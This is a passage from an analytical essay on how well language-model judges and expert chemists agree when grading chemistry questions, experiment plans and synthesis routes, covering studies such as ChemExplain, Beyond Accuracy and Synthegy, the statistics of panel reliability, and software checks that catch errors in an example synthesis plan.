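A current judge would probably reject the phenol route to acetaminophen. If Krumdick and colleagues' pattern holds for chemistry, judges can now be trusted on many more questions without a reference answer. But developers now give agents harder problems, so a judge built on the same model as the agent still has to grade problems that it cannot solve.

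Good scores on chemistry questions may also overstate how well a model can judge a full synthesis. The Decoder reports that in Song and colleagues' larger projects, the models scored high on questions related to synthesis planning but proposed routes that did not work. A model that proposes such a route presumably predicts that it will work, so it would probably approve the route as a judge.

Knowing the answer does not guarantee a correct grade either. When GPT-4o graded single answers without a reference, its kappa was only 0.46 on questions it had solved. The uneven scores suggest testing a prospective judge separately on each type of task. On these numbers, GPT-5 might be reasonable for first-pass grading of single synthesis steps, but it should not be used without a reference to grade structures worked out from NMR spectra.

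## How closely later model judges match experts

Testing a judge on each type of task requires chemists to grade the same items by hand. Several teams have done this since ChemCrow, and most report good agreement. The judges mostly graded exam questions, reasoning about experiments and the strategy behind synthetic routes. They rarely assessed whether a finished answer was chemically right.

### Samples with few wrong answers

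Agreement depends heavily on how many bad answers the sample contains. *ChemOrch* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses GPT-4o to write chemistry questions, then answers them with the help of chemistry software, to produce material for training and testing other models. Human evaluators found 85.14% of its answers factually correct, so a judge that approved every answer would agree with the evaluators about 85% of the time.

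The system answered 75% of questions about molecular names and properties correctly, while GPT-4o without tools answered only 22.5% correctly. The same judge's agreement would therefore fall from 75% on the system's answers to 22.5% on GPT-4o's. The answers written without tools are also more like the ones that misled EvaluatorGPT.

The highest agreement figures in chemistry come from a sample with hardly any bad questions. *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 1,180 multiple-choice questions about why a molecule or reaction behaves as it does, with the correct explanations taken from published papers. GPT-5.2 scored 1,264 draft questions from 1 to 5 on four criteria and accepted those that averaged at least 4. Eight chemists, five of them faculty members, then scored 600 of the accepted questions on the same criteria. Both GPT-5.2 and the chemists were rating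 the questions, with the correct answer already labelled.

| Criterion | Chemists' average score | AC2 between chemists | AC2 between judge and chemists | Average gap between judge and chemists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong options are plausible | 4.50 | 0.909 | 0.948 | 0.50 |
| Question is meaningful | 4.42 | 0.898 | 0.936 | 0.51 |
| Only one answer is defensible | 4.43 | 0.899 | 0.929 | 0.41 |
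| Question requires the drawing | 4.75 | 0.946 | 0.861 | 0.79 |

The judge's agreement with the chemists (AC2) averaged 0.919 over the four criteria, slightly above the chemists' agreement with one another (0.913). Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did as well or better.

However, all 600 questions had already passed the judge's screening, and the chemists' own scores put every one of them above the pass mark too. AC2, like AC1, is very forgiving in such a sample. In an invented example, a chemist gives half the questions a 4 and half a 5, while a judge gives every question a 5. With the quadratic weights that Chen and colleagues used, a one-point difference on a five-point scale still counts as 15/16 of an agreement. The weighted agreement is 0.969 and the agreement expected by chance is 0.352, so

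AC2 = (0.969 − 0.352) / (1 − 0.352) ≈ 0.95.

A judge that cannot tell one question from another would thus beat GPT-5.2's average. GPT-5.2 did not behave like this hypothetical judge, but on the last criterion its scores differed from the chemists' by nearly 0.8 points on average, and it still reached an AC2 of 0.861.

Chen and colleagues partly addressed this problem by giving the chemists 60 rejected questions without revealing the judge's decision. The judge and the chemists both gave these questions an average score of 3.68, so the rejections were not arbitrary. But equal averages do not show whether the judge and the chemists marked down the same questions.

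The study also leaves open how well GPT-5.2 would grade explanations that a model wrote itself. The strongest of the 12 models that took the finished test chose the right explanation 78.6% of the time. If that model graded written explanations without an answer key, it might well accept the wrong ones it would have chosen itself.

### Single answers and averages

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) had model judges grade something closer to an agent's normal output. Schwaller also co-authored ChemCrow. Ten language-model agents had to identify which of 20 candidate mechanisms described how a catalyst turns a starting material into a product. In each of five rounds, the agent chose starting concentrations and explained its choice. A program then simulated the reaction and reported how well each mechanism fitted the data so far.

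GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the agents' written reasoning from 0 to 2 on four steps:

- belief update, or keeping the mechanisms that the data support
- hypothesis discrimination, or stating how those mechanisms differ
- experiment design, or choosing conditions that probe the difference
- predictive reasoning, or stating what each mechanism would lead a chemist to observe

The judges had the list of mechanisms and the latest fit figures, but no reference answer or result from the experiment the agent was proposing. The researchers averaged the two judges' scores and left out any score a judge gave its own model's work.

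In one pair of examples, two agents had narrowed the possibilities to the same few mechanisms. One proposed running the reaction with very little starting material. A mechanism that needs an extra molecule of it should then slow down or stall, while mechanisms that rely on an activated catalyst should keep going. The other agent wanted to know whether the catalyst's activation was reversible and proposed adding product. This sounds reasonable but would not answer the question, because product plays no direct part in that activation. The judges detected the flaw and gave the second agent half marks for design and prediction, while the first received full marks.

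Two researchers with chemistry expertise, both from the same laboratory as the study's authors, independently graded 60 of these passages on experiment design and predictive reasoning. They did not know which model had written a passage or how the judges had scored it. These are the rank correlations:

| What the graders scored | Between the two chemists | Judges and chemist 1 | Judges and chemist 2 |
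|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive reasoning, single passages | 0.651 | 0.590 | 0.723 |
| Predictive reasoning, averages per agent | 0.940 | 0.862 | 0.920 |
| Experiment design, single passages | 0.727 | 0.407 | 0.535 |
| Experiment design, averages per agent | 0.596 | 0.579 | 0.820 |

On predictive reasoning, the judges agreed with each chemist about as well as the chemists agreed with each other. On experiment design, their agreement with the chemists was weaker for single passages. The 95% intervals are wide, at 0.51 to 0.90 between the two chemists and 0.14 to 0.63 between the judges and chemist 1. Still, experiment design matters more for a comparison with ChemCrow, because grading a synthesis plan also means deciding whether a proposal would do what its author claims.

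Most of the correlations rise when the researchers average each agent's scores, because errors on single passages cancel out. If a judge fails an agent's one sound answer and passes its one unsound answer, the agent's average still matches a chemist's. When the two judges scored experiment design on 400 passages, the correlation between their scores was 0.545 on single passages but 0.982 on the averages for the ten agents. A judge may therefore be good enough to rank agents and still be a poor guide to whether a particular plan is safe to follow.

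Before the two chemists took part, one of the study's authors graded 30 passages on all four steps. A comparison with the judges' scores gives a measure of their leniency:

| Step | Judges' average score minus the author's | Average size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Belief update | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| Hypothesis discrimination | +0.10 | 0.17 |
| Experiment design | +0.05 | 0.32 |
| Predictive reasoning | 0.00 | 0.30 |

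The judges graded only slightly higher than the author, by 0.075 points overall on the two-point scale. A judge as lenient as EvaluatorGPT would have shown much larger positive differences. For predictive reasoning, the judges' grades differed from the author's by 0.30 points on average, but the net difference was zero because the overly high and overly low grades balanced out.

When both model judges gave a passage full marks for predictive reasoning, the chemists nearly always did too. Both judges gave the top score of 2 to 17 passages, not counting those written by the judge models. The published averages imply that one chemist gave 15 of these a 2, one a 1 and one a 0, while the other chemist gave 16 a 2 and one a 1.

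There is much less evidence on bad passages. Only three passages got a 0 from both judges for predictive reasoning, and none did for experiment design. Kuroki and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sufficiently test the low end of the design scale.

### Agreement on criteria that do not require correct chemistry

A judge and a chemist can also agree on a score even when the criterion has little to do with whether the work is correct. The rubric requires specific predictions that distinguish the mechanisms for full marks on predictive reasoning, but it does not explicitly require those predictions to be correct.

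When Kuroki and colleagues told nine agents to go through the four steps explicitly, predictive-reasoning scores rose for all nine. But the change in how often an agent's experiments identified the true mechanism ranged from a loss of 5.5 percentage points to a gain of 4.5, and none of the nine changes was distinguishable from zero. The agents wrote more of what earned points on the rubric without clearly choosing better experiments.

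Under the ordinary instructions, scores for experiment design had a correlation of 0.92 with the agents' accuracy, compared with 0.74 for predictive reasoning. Ten agents are too few to be sure the difference is real, but if it is, predictive reasoning was the weaker guide to accuracy even though judges and chemists agreed best on it. Neither group saw the outcomes of the proposed experiments, so their agreement could not show which criterion better predicted accuracy.

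EvaluatorGPT's instructions in the April 2023 preprint had the same weakness, more severely. A chemist told to grade only the clarity and coverage of GPT-4's answers might also have given many of them high marks, which would have made the agreement figure look good.

*LLMs as Lab Engineers* (Chen, Monshizadeh and colleagues, 2026) tests models on practical advice about two instruments that separate mixtures and weigh the molecules in them, including how to check that an instrument is ready and how to find faults. The six grading criteria are specificity, correctness, usefulness, feasibility, misinformation risk and error handling. Judging whether advice is correct takes much more knowledge of chemistry than judging whether it is specific. Studies should therefore measure a model judge's agreement with chemists separately for each criterion, because the average over all six could be high even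 if the judge regularly missed wrong advice.

### The choice of experts

Agreement can also change with the panel. *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery via Large-Scale Synthesis Dataset and Expert-Level LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares several judges of materials synthesis with eight experts and with the three experts whose confidence was highest. These are the correlations with each group's consensus on the overall score:

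| Judge | Three high-confidence experts | All eight experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August version | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, November version | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| ROUGE-L (overlap with a reference text) | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The August version looks better with the small panel and the November version with the full one, but this difference may be chance. For GPT-4o-mini, the paper reports a correlation of 0.45 with a p-value of 0.05, which implies that the experts graded only about 20 items. With 20 items, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.92.

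Even so, both versions did far better than ROUGE-L, whose scores had almost no relationship to the experts' scores. ROUGE-L is a very low standard for a judge to beat because it counts shared words, and a recipe can share most of its words with a good one and still have the wrong temperature.

### Routes scored against a chemist's strategy

In the ChemCrow paper, Andres M Bran and colleagues called GPT-4 unusable as a judge where facts matter. Two years after that paper's first preprint, Bran published a planning method that depends on language models as judges. *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation* (Bran, Neukomm and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models are poor at writing valid molecular structures but good at analysing them. The method therefore leaves the writing to conventional software and uses the model only to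 evaluate.

A chemist names a target molecule and describes the kind of route they want, such as one that builds a particular ring early. A conventional planning program, AiZynthFinder, generates many possible routes. The method turns each route into text, with a SMILES string for every molecule and the change made at each step. A language model then analyses how well each route matches the chemist's request and gives it a score. The chemist gets the routes ranked by score, each with an explanation.

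To test the judges, the researchers wrote a scoring script for each request. For example, if the chemist wants a ring to form early, the script looks for reactions that form rings. A route gets a high score if such a reaction occurs far from the final product, a lower score if it occurs closer to it, and the minimum if no ring forms. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the model's scores and the script's.

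Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 performed similarly to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o-mini was no better than random choice even on short routes. On the hardest target, with routes of up to 50 reactions, every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet struggled to pick out the right routes, and even its scores were far from ideal. The models' analyses often grouped several reactions together and missed important details, or confused a reaction's position in the route.

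The researchers also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet published routes to two molecules, atorvastatin and the poison strychnine. They described the strategy of one route and checked whether the model would score that route above the others. It gave the matching atorvastatin route 9 out of 10 and identified the reaction that matched the description. It also recognised Robert Woodward's famous strychnine synthesis from a description of its strategy. Much has been written about both molecules, so some of these routes may have been in the model's training data. The researchers report several kinds of failure on strychnine, some of which they attribute to training that favours short, simple and optimistic answers.

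This success is compatible with EvaluatorGPT's failure. A short script can check from the route itself whether a ring forms early. That check doesn't establish whether the reaction would work, and a route could match the chemist's request perfectly and still fail in the laboratory. There was also little in the routes' style to mislead the judge, because they all came from the same program in the same format, without persuasive prose, claims to have checked the result or advice on safety.

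The method therefore suggests a way to grade an agent's synthesis plan. Software could first reduce the plan to its structures and reactions, and the judge could then answer narrow questions about them. GPT-4's plan for Takemoto's catalyst, with its leftover alcohol, would have been harder to defend in this form. The conversion would need care, though, because names and described reactions can conflict, as they did in that plan.

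### Choosing the next step of a mechanism

The same paper by Bran and colleagues includes a harder test of chemical judgment, in which most of the options are wrong. A reaction mechanism describes, step by step, how electrons move as the starting materials become the product. The researchers broke the mechanisms of 12 reactions into two types of elementary move, one in which a bond weakens or breaks and another in which an atom with a spare pair of electrons attacks an atom that can accept them.

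For every correct move, the researchers generated five alternatives that their rules allowed. The model saw the reaction, the correct moves up to that point and one of the six options, and rated that option from 0 to 10. It succeeded only if it scored the correct move above all five alternatives, so a tie counted as a failure. Random choice would succeed 17% of the time.

| Judge | Average success over the 12 reactions | Best reaction | Worst reaction |
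|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 70% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 80% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 95% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 100% | 42% |

The two Claude versions date from October 2024 and February 2025, so the average improved by 12 points in about four months. The choice of judge also made a large difference. A team might have concluded that language models cannot do this job if it had tested only GPT-4o, or that the problem was solved if it had tested only Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the simplest reactions.

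Even the best judge made too many mistakes to approve a whole mechanism by itself. If errors were independent, a judge that was right on 79% of moves would have only about a 15% chance of getting an eight-move mechanism entirely right. The actual method can compensate for some errors because it searches several paths without having to commit to the top-scoring move each time.

The researchers also gave the judges a written description of the mechanism, which helped the weaker models most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained less because it already did well. The description works much like the expert answers that Krumdick and colleagues gave their judges.

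### The chemists' check of the route scores

The scripts can check whether a route has a specified feature, but only a chemist can judge whether the model understands a strategy as a chemist would. The journal version of the study appeared in *Matter* in April 2026, and the method is now called Synthegy. According to EPFL's *AI helps chemists design molecules step by step*, 36 chemists made 368 valid evaluations in a double-blind test, and their judgments matched the system's 71.2% of the time on average.

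How good 71.2% agreement is depends on the number of options in each evaluation. If the chemists were choosing between two routes, guessing would give 50%, and 71.2% would be a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.42. With more options, the same percentage would indicate stronger agreement. The sampling error is about five percentage points either way if the 368 evaluations were independent, but it is probably somewhat larger because each chemist made about ten of them.

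The 71% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often chemists agree with one another about strategy, which EPFL does not report. Strategy is partly a matter of taste. A judge at 71% would be close to the practical limit if two chemists agreed only 75% of the time, but well short of it if they agreed 95% of the time.

*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review, considers the result stronger evidence than pictures of which parts of a molecule a model attends to, because chemists outside the system provided the standard. This is a fair point about how the model handles strategy, but the 71% does not measure whether the model can detect an impossible reaction.

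EPFL also says the method can assess whether reactions are feasible and detect unnecessary protecting steps. EvaluatorGPT had praised the unnecessary protecting groups in GPT-4's Takemoto plan. But EPFL gives no separate figures for either ability, so the 71.2% could combine a high success rate on simple requests with a low one on feasibility.

### Long, wrong answers without a reference

None of these studies repeats the conditions under which EvaluatorGPT failed. It read long, fluent answers, many of them wrong, with no reference, and chemists graded the same answers for correctness. The later studies each keep some of these conditions and change others:

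| Study | What the judge read | Wrong or poor items | What the judge had to help it | Standard for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemCrow | Long written answers | Many | Nothing beyond the task and both answers | Four chemists |
| Route scoring | Routes in a uniform format | Many that did not match the request | The chemist's request | Scripts, later 36 chemists |
| Mechanism moves | One formal move at a time | Five out of six | The correct moves so far | Known mechanisms |
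| ChemExplain | Multiple-choice questions | None below the chemists' pass mark among 600, plus 60 rejected questions | The labelled answer | Eight chemists |
| Experiment planning | Written reasoning by agents | Few with the lowest scores | The candidate mechanisms and their fit to the data | Two chemists |

The experiment-planning study is closest in form to Cai and colleagues' tests, because its judges read free text by agents of very different quality and had no reference answer. Its results suggest that current judges can recognise good reasoning about experiments, at least when two strong judges agree and the rubric states what to look for. The mechanism test is closest in the proportion of wrong options, but its incorrect moves came without the kind of plausible explanation that misled the judges in Cai and colleagues' tests.

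For the missing test, researchers would have to give a current judge complete synthesis plans with convincing explanations and no reference, have chemists mark each plan as workable or not, and publish the judge's false-pass rate for single plans. The sample would need many wrong plans to estimate that rate precisely. If the judge passed 2 of 10 wrong plans, the 95% interval for its false-pass rate would run from about 6% to 51%. If it passed 20 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 13% to 29%.

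A small model without tools can write hundreds of wrong plans in an afternoon, so the main constraint is the chemists' time. A team could use less of it by taking sound routes from the literature and planting one known error in each, although planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make themselves. Testing the judge on both planted errors and real model answers would show whether it handles them equally well.

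## How reliable the expert chemists are

Such a test would treat the chemists' verdicts as correct. But chemists who judge the same routes or molecules often disagree, and some contradict their own earlier choices. How much this matters for grading depends on what they were judging.

### Blind choices between synthesis routes

*Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses* (Segler, Preuss and Waller, 2017) describes a program that works backwards from a target molecule to compounds a laboratory can buy. Neural networks trained on about 12 million published reactions guide its search. To assess the program's routes, the researchers asked 45 postgraduate organic chemistry students in Münster and Shanghai to choose between two routes to the same molecule. Neither the students nor the people running the test knew where each route came from.

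In the first test, the students chose between a route from the literature and one from the program, both with the same number of steps. Over nine targets and 128 choices, they picked the literature route 43% of the time and the program's route 57%. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size (p = 0.26). In the second test, they compared the program's routes with those from an older search method that lacked the neural networks and often proposed reactions that would not work on the molecule in question. The students chose the program's route in 68% of 129 choices, a result that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.013).

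The students said which route they preferred, not which one they thought a computer had written, so the test doesn't quite establish the abstract's claim that chemists can no longer distinguish the program's routes from real ones. The sample was also small enough that, even if every choice was independent, the true preference for the program could be anywhere from about 48% to 66%.

In one pair, the students may have favoured the literature route because it used a Grignard reaction, a standard way to join carbon atoms, while the program used a less conventional but chemically reasonable reaction. In another, they favoured the literature route, which they saw as more convergent, meaning that it builds large pieces separately and joins them late. Neither preference implies that the program's route would fail.

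The students' preference was clearer in the second test, where some routes contained unworkable steps. This would be expected if chemists agree more about errors than about elegance. The students still chose the older method's route about a third of the time, but some of its routes may have been sound, so not all of these choices were necessarily missed errors.

### How medicinal chemists choose molecules

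Medicinal chemists, who design drug molecules, disagree much more about which compounds look promising. In 2002, the drug company Pharmacia had 13 of them review about 22,000 compounds for its collection and reject any that seemed undesirable. In *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds*, Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram (2004) used this review to test how consistent the chemists were. They divided the compounds into 11 lists and secretly added to each the same 250 compounds that a senior chemist had already rejected. Most of the chemists reviewed two lists, so they judged these 250 compounds twice.

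The chemists were not very consistent. *Derek Lowe considers what makes a good looking drug molecule* reports that any two chemists rejected the same compound about 23% of the time, or 28% for the hidden compounds. When a chemist saw the hidden compounds a second time, the rejection rate was only 50%. Lowe, a medicinal chemist, suspects that the drudgery of reading 2,000 structures contributed.

In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) looked for the reasons behind such disagreement. They asked 19 chemists to select the fragments worth developing from about 4,000 small molecular fragments. At least three-quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, rejecting 7% and accepting 1%.

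Part of the disagreement came from how the chemists understood the task. Those who said they selected only the best fragments accepted 13% on average, while those who said they excluded only the worst accepted 61%. Two chemists could therefore have ranked the fragments in the same order and still disagreed on nearly half of them. Chemists grading synthesis plans as pass or fail could disagree for the same reason unless the instructions define a pass.

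Kutchukian and colleagues also built statistical models of each chemist's choices. One or two properties, such as the arrangement of rings, predicted most chemists' choices fairly well, but the chemists said they had used about eight. Fragment size mattered most for one chemist, but that chemist did not list it. An expert's comments may therefore be a poor guide to how the expert chose a grade, and the same problem arises with EvaluatorGPT's comments.

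Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, made the task simpler by showing two molecules at a time. They collected more than 5,000 choices from 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis. In two preliminary rounds, with 9 and 14 chemists, everyone judged the same 200 pairs, and 20 pairs appeared twice:

| | First round | Second round |
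|---|---|---|
| Agreement between chemists (Fleiss' kappa, for more than two graders) | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Agreement with own earlier choice (Cohen's kappa) | 0.60 | 0.59 |

When two options are equally likely to be chosen, a kappa of 0.40 means that two chemists agree on 70% of pairs, and 0.32 means 66%. Each chemist's consistency with their own earlier choices sets a practical limit on this agreement, because someone who often reverses a choice cannot agree very closely with anyone else.

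The researchers deliberately left the question vague. They asked the chemists to imagine an early search for a drug and pick the compound they would follow up, without saying how to weigh ease of synthesis against other qualities. They wanted quick, intuitive answers, so these figures are weak evidence of how well chemists agree after careful checking.

*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* uses 1,000 of these choices to test whether language models share chemists' preferences. If two chemists agree on about 68% of pairs, even a model that always picked the majority's favourite would match an individual chemist at most about 80% of the time. A model that scored 70% would therefore be only about 10 points below that ceiling, and its misses would not show that it lacked chemical knowledge.

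### Questions of fact and questions of taste

A chemist who approved a route to acetaminophen from phenol and acetic anhydride would be making a factual error. Chemists who disagree about which of two sound routes is more elegant may both have good reasons, because elegance is a matter of taste. Some factual questions, such as whether an untried reaction will work, are also hard to answer without an experiment.

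Chemists seem to agree more when the question is more factual. Kutchukian and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which chemists rated compounds. The correlation between two chemists' ratings was about 0.63 to 0.75 for how drug-like the compounds were. For how easy they would be to make, it was 0.71 to 0.79 in one study and 0.85 to 0.92 in another. Ease of synthesis still involves some opinion, but it depends more directly on which reactions work.

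Experts can also agree on clear cases but disagree on borderline ones. In *The use of 2D fingerprint methods*, 143 experts judged each of 100 pairs of molecules as similar or not similar. At least 90% of them gave the same answer on 59 pairs, and they were more divided on the other 41. "Similar" has no exact definition, so disagreement on those 41 pairs does not make the near-unanimous answers less trustworthy.

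Kutchukian and colleagues argue that consensus depends on the problem as well as on expertise, so the disagreements among medicinal chemists do not necessarily count against their judgment in general. They would if consensus were the mark of an expert, which is one view in research on expertise. Studies have found, however, that agreement is high among weather forecasters and low among stockbrokers. In drug discovery, several different molecules can become good drugs for the same target, so two chemists can make different choices and both succeed.

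This argument explains why chemists disagree with each other, but not why one chemist rejects a compound on one list and accepts it on the next. Such reversals are noise, which can affect factual grading too. Noise was probably a smaller problem for the ChemCrow panel, whose members read two answers to each of 13 tasks instead of thousands of structures. A missing nitrogen, unlike an unattractive structure, also gives a grader a definite reason for a verdict.

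The ChemCrow panel graded whether the chemistry was correct, which is mostly a matter of fact, and chose the more satisfying answer, which is largely a matter of taste. The studies of medicinal chemists therefore give more reason to doubt the panel's preferences than its findings that particular syntheses were wrong.

### Errors that experts overlook

Experts can miss errors even when they know the facts. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, tested this under favourable conditions by having scientists judge answers about their own papers. The answers came from Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model that was given passages from the papers.

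The researchers first used 68 question-answer pairs to develop a schema of 20 error patterns in seven categories, including incorrect answers, incomplete answers and failures to combine information from several papers. A language-model developer and the two scientists who had written the questions each described the errors they found. Of the 49 descriptions, 20 were common to both sides, 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. In one case, a scientist noticed that an answer misrepresented the order of tests on a microphone array, an error the developer missed.

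Ten other scientists at NASA, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, then took part in individual two-hour sessions. Each had written 12 questions about three of their own papers. They first commented freely on the answers, then went through them again with a list of questions based on the schema. These are the numbers of scientists who noticed some of the errors:

| Error | Without the list | With the list |
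|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right general idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Left out important references | 2 | 3 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The scientists were good at finding substantive errors without help. One rejected a fluent definition of a diffractive optic because it explained the device by reflection, refraction and absorption instead of diffraction. But only one noticed invented citation details unprompted, because that scientist's own name was wrong in the citation. With the list, eight found such errors according to the table, although the text names only five.

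The list may not explain all of the improvement, because the scientists were also reading the answers for a second time. The study also cannot show what share of the errors the scientists missed, because it has no complete record of the errors in each answer. A newer model might make fewer obvious mistakes, so a larger share of the mistakes left for experts to find could be subtle.

The experts who rightly rejected GPT-4's Takemoto plan also did not mention the step that makes an aniline from itself. The omission did not affect their verdict, but when experts approve a plan, a single missed error can make the approval wrong.

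### Knowing when an outcome is predictable

Approving a new synthesis also means predicting that its reactions will work. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues) measured how well experts and language models predict the outcomes of experiments. Its 405 questions are based on physics, biology and chemistry studies published after March 2025, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the results in training. Each question describes an experiment's set-up and asks for the outcome.

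Experts were right about 20% of the time, and the models' accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%. In chemistry, Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.1%, GPT-5.2 scored 19.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 15.7%. Newer models have since replaced these, but the low expert score still suggests that, on new research, an expert's opinion is often a poor substitute for the experiment.

The experts had a good sense of which outcomes they could predict. For each question, the experts and the models rated how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment and how confident they were in their answer. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they rated infeasible to predict to about 80% on those they rated feasible. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20% even when they reported very high confidence and rated the outcome highly predictable.

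The 80% accuracy probably applies to a small share of the questions. If every question had been either clearly feasible or clearly infeasible, an overall accuracy of 20% would mean that the experts considered only one in five feasible. A language model did some of the grading, applying expert-written rubrics to free-text answers. This makes the exact scores somewhat uncertain, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 5% to 80%.

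Experts should therefore be able to mark an answer as impossible to judge without an experiment. If they must score every plan from 1 to 10, that information is lost, because a 5 could mean that the plan is mediocre or that the grader is uncertain. Most of the ChemCrow tasks had standard targets or reactions, where experts should be relatively reliable. They will more often be unreliable when they grade agents that propose new reactions.

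### What a panel of four can support

Averaging the grades of several chemists reduces the effect of individual taste and carelessness. If the grades of any two chemists have a correlation of r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k chemists:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A reliability of 1 would mean that another panel of the same size and kind would order the answers identically.

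| Correlation between two chemists | Reliability of four chemists' average | Chemists needed for a reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.73 | 14 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 4 |
| 0.85 | 0.96 | 2 |

Four chemists are enough for reliable grades if their grades correlate at about 0.7, but too few if they agree as little as chemists do about which molecules are attractive. The two chemists in Kuroki and colleagues' study of experiment planning came close to a correlation of 0.7 on single passages. The correlation for the ChemCrow panel is unknown because Bran and colleagues published only average grades.

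A panel of this size can show that a particular answer is wrong if it gives a reason others can check. It can also support the claim that two systems differ greatly in average correctness on the tasks it graded. Its grades are much weaker evidence for small differences or for claims about chemistry in general, because adding graders would not make the 13 tasks more representative.

Averaging can also hide the most important grade. Suppose three chemists give a plan a 9 and the fourth gives it a 2 because one reagent would destroy the product. The average of 7.25 suggests a good plan with minor faults, but the plan is worthless if the fourth chemist is right. On questions of fact, a panel should publish its individual grades and settle such conflicts by checking the chemistry rather than averaging or voting.

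The fourth chemist in this example might be the only one who has worked with that type of reaction. Matching specialists to tasks makes it more likely that someone on the panel will recognise a problem, as the NASA scientist recognised the wrong sequence of tests. It also means the members' votes should not always count equally.

Graders should also work alone at first. Choung and colleagues note that people who rate items on a scale tend to start from an anchor and adjust from there, which is one reason their study asked for comparisons between pairs instead. A colleague's grade could easily become that anchor, so four grades given after a discussion may agree closely without being four independent opinions.

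Blinding works best when the answers also look alike. In *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026), expert chemists saw one key step at a time, with a drawing of the reaction and the target. Steps from published syntheses and from a planning tool appeared in scrambled order. This format removes nearly all the differences in prose and length that could have revealed the source of the ChemCrow answers. But the tool selected its own key steps, while the researchers identified those in the literature separately, so the tool may have had an advantage if it selected its most attractive steps. Chemists who see only one step also cannot detect a fault that runs through a whole route, such as the alcohol that never becomes a nitrogen in GPT-4's Takemoto plan.

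Graders need time to look things up. Segler and colleagues note that a thorough literature search can take hours for each step of a route. At two hours per step, one chemist would need 12 hours to check a six-step plan, and a panel of four would need a combined 48 hours.

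## Checks by software, reference answers, rubrics and experiments

Experts spend some of those hours on work that a computer can do in seconds, such as converting names into structures and counting atoms. Experts can also do part of the grading in advance by writing an answer key or a list of criteria that a model then applies. Another way to check a synthesis is to run the reaction.

### Software checks on a synthesis plan

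ChemCrow's toolkit contained the main parts of a software grader. Bran and colleagues describe one tool that converts names into SMILES strings, using two databases and then OPSIN, another that lists the functional groups in a structure, and a third that calculates molecular weight. EvaluatorGPT could not call these tools.

GPT-4's six-step plan for Takemoto's catalyst shows what such checks can find:

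| Check | Fault found in GPT-4's plan |
|---|---|
| Convert each name into a structure | The ring names in steps 1 and 2 put an R label on an atom that cannot be a stereocentre |
| Compare each step's starting material with its product | Step 3 makes an aniline from itself |
| Check that every atom has a possible number of bonds (its valence) | None |
| Check that the reactants supply every atom in the product | Step 4 lacks a nitrogen |
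| Check that each step uses the products of earlier steps | None |
| Work out each product and compare the last one with the target | An alcohol and a second sulfur remain, and the dimethylamino group is missing |
| Predict what the reactants in each step would form | Probably the impossible isothiocyanate in step 2 |

A program would catch the aniline step because both names give the same structure. None of these checks would flag the unnecessary protecting groups, since a wasteful route can still work.

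The atom check can miss errors because chemists usually leave by-products out of a plan. A program can therefore require only that the reactants supply every atom in the product, not that both sides have equal numbers of atoms. The misnamed compound in step 1 has eight carbons and the reactants have 14. It could still pass the check, because the other six carbons could have left in a by-product.

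Even a perfectly balanced equation can describe a reaction that fails. If triethylamine replaces diethylamine in the synthesis of DEET, the atoms still add up, with chloroethane as the by-product:

C₆H₁₅N + C₈H₇ClO → C₁₂H₁₇NO + C₂H₅Cl

A program can find the leftover alcohol in the Takemoto plan only if it works out each product from its reactants and carries that product into the next step. Comparing compound names between steps finds nothing wrong, because step 5 uses the compounds named in steps 2 and 4. A program that reads only the name of the final product would accept the whole route, because GPT-4 names the target as the product of step 6.

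ChemCrow's one-step plan passes the rule-based checks if the program ignores stereochemistry. A stricter program would flag the incomplete label "trans".

Simple arithmetic also reveals errors in the laboratory write-up. For Takemoto's catalyst, Bran and colleagues list 0.3 ml of a 1-molar amine solution as 3 millimoles, but that volume contains 0.3 millimoles. Their procedure for Schreiner's catalyst, a related thiourea, has the same tenfold error.

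These checks take almost no effort to run; most of the work is turning prose into a list of reactants, products and conditions. Step 2 of GPT-4's plan, for example, does not name its starting material, so someone has to infer it. A language model could do this, but it might also repair a faulty plan, say by replacing the wrong ring name with the silyl ether that GPT-4 described. The converter should therefore record any conflict between a name and its description instead of choosing one.

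### Prediction tools shared by agent and grader

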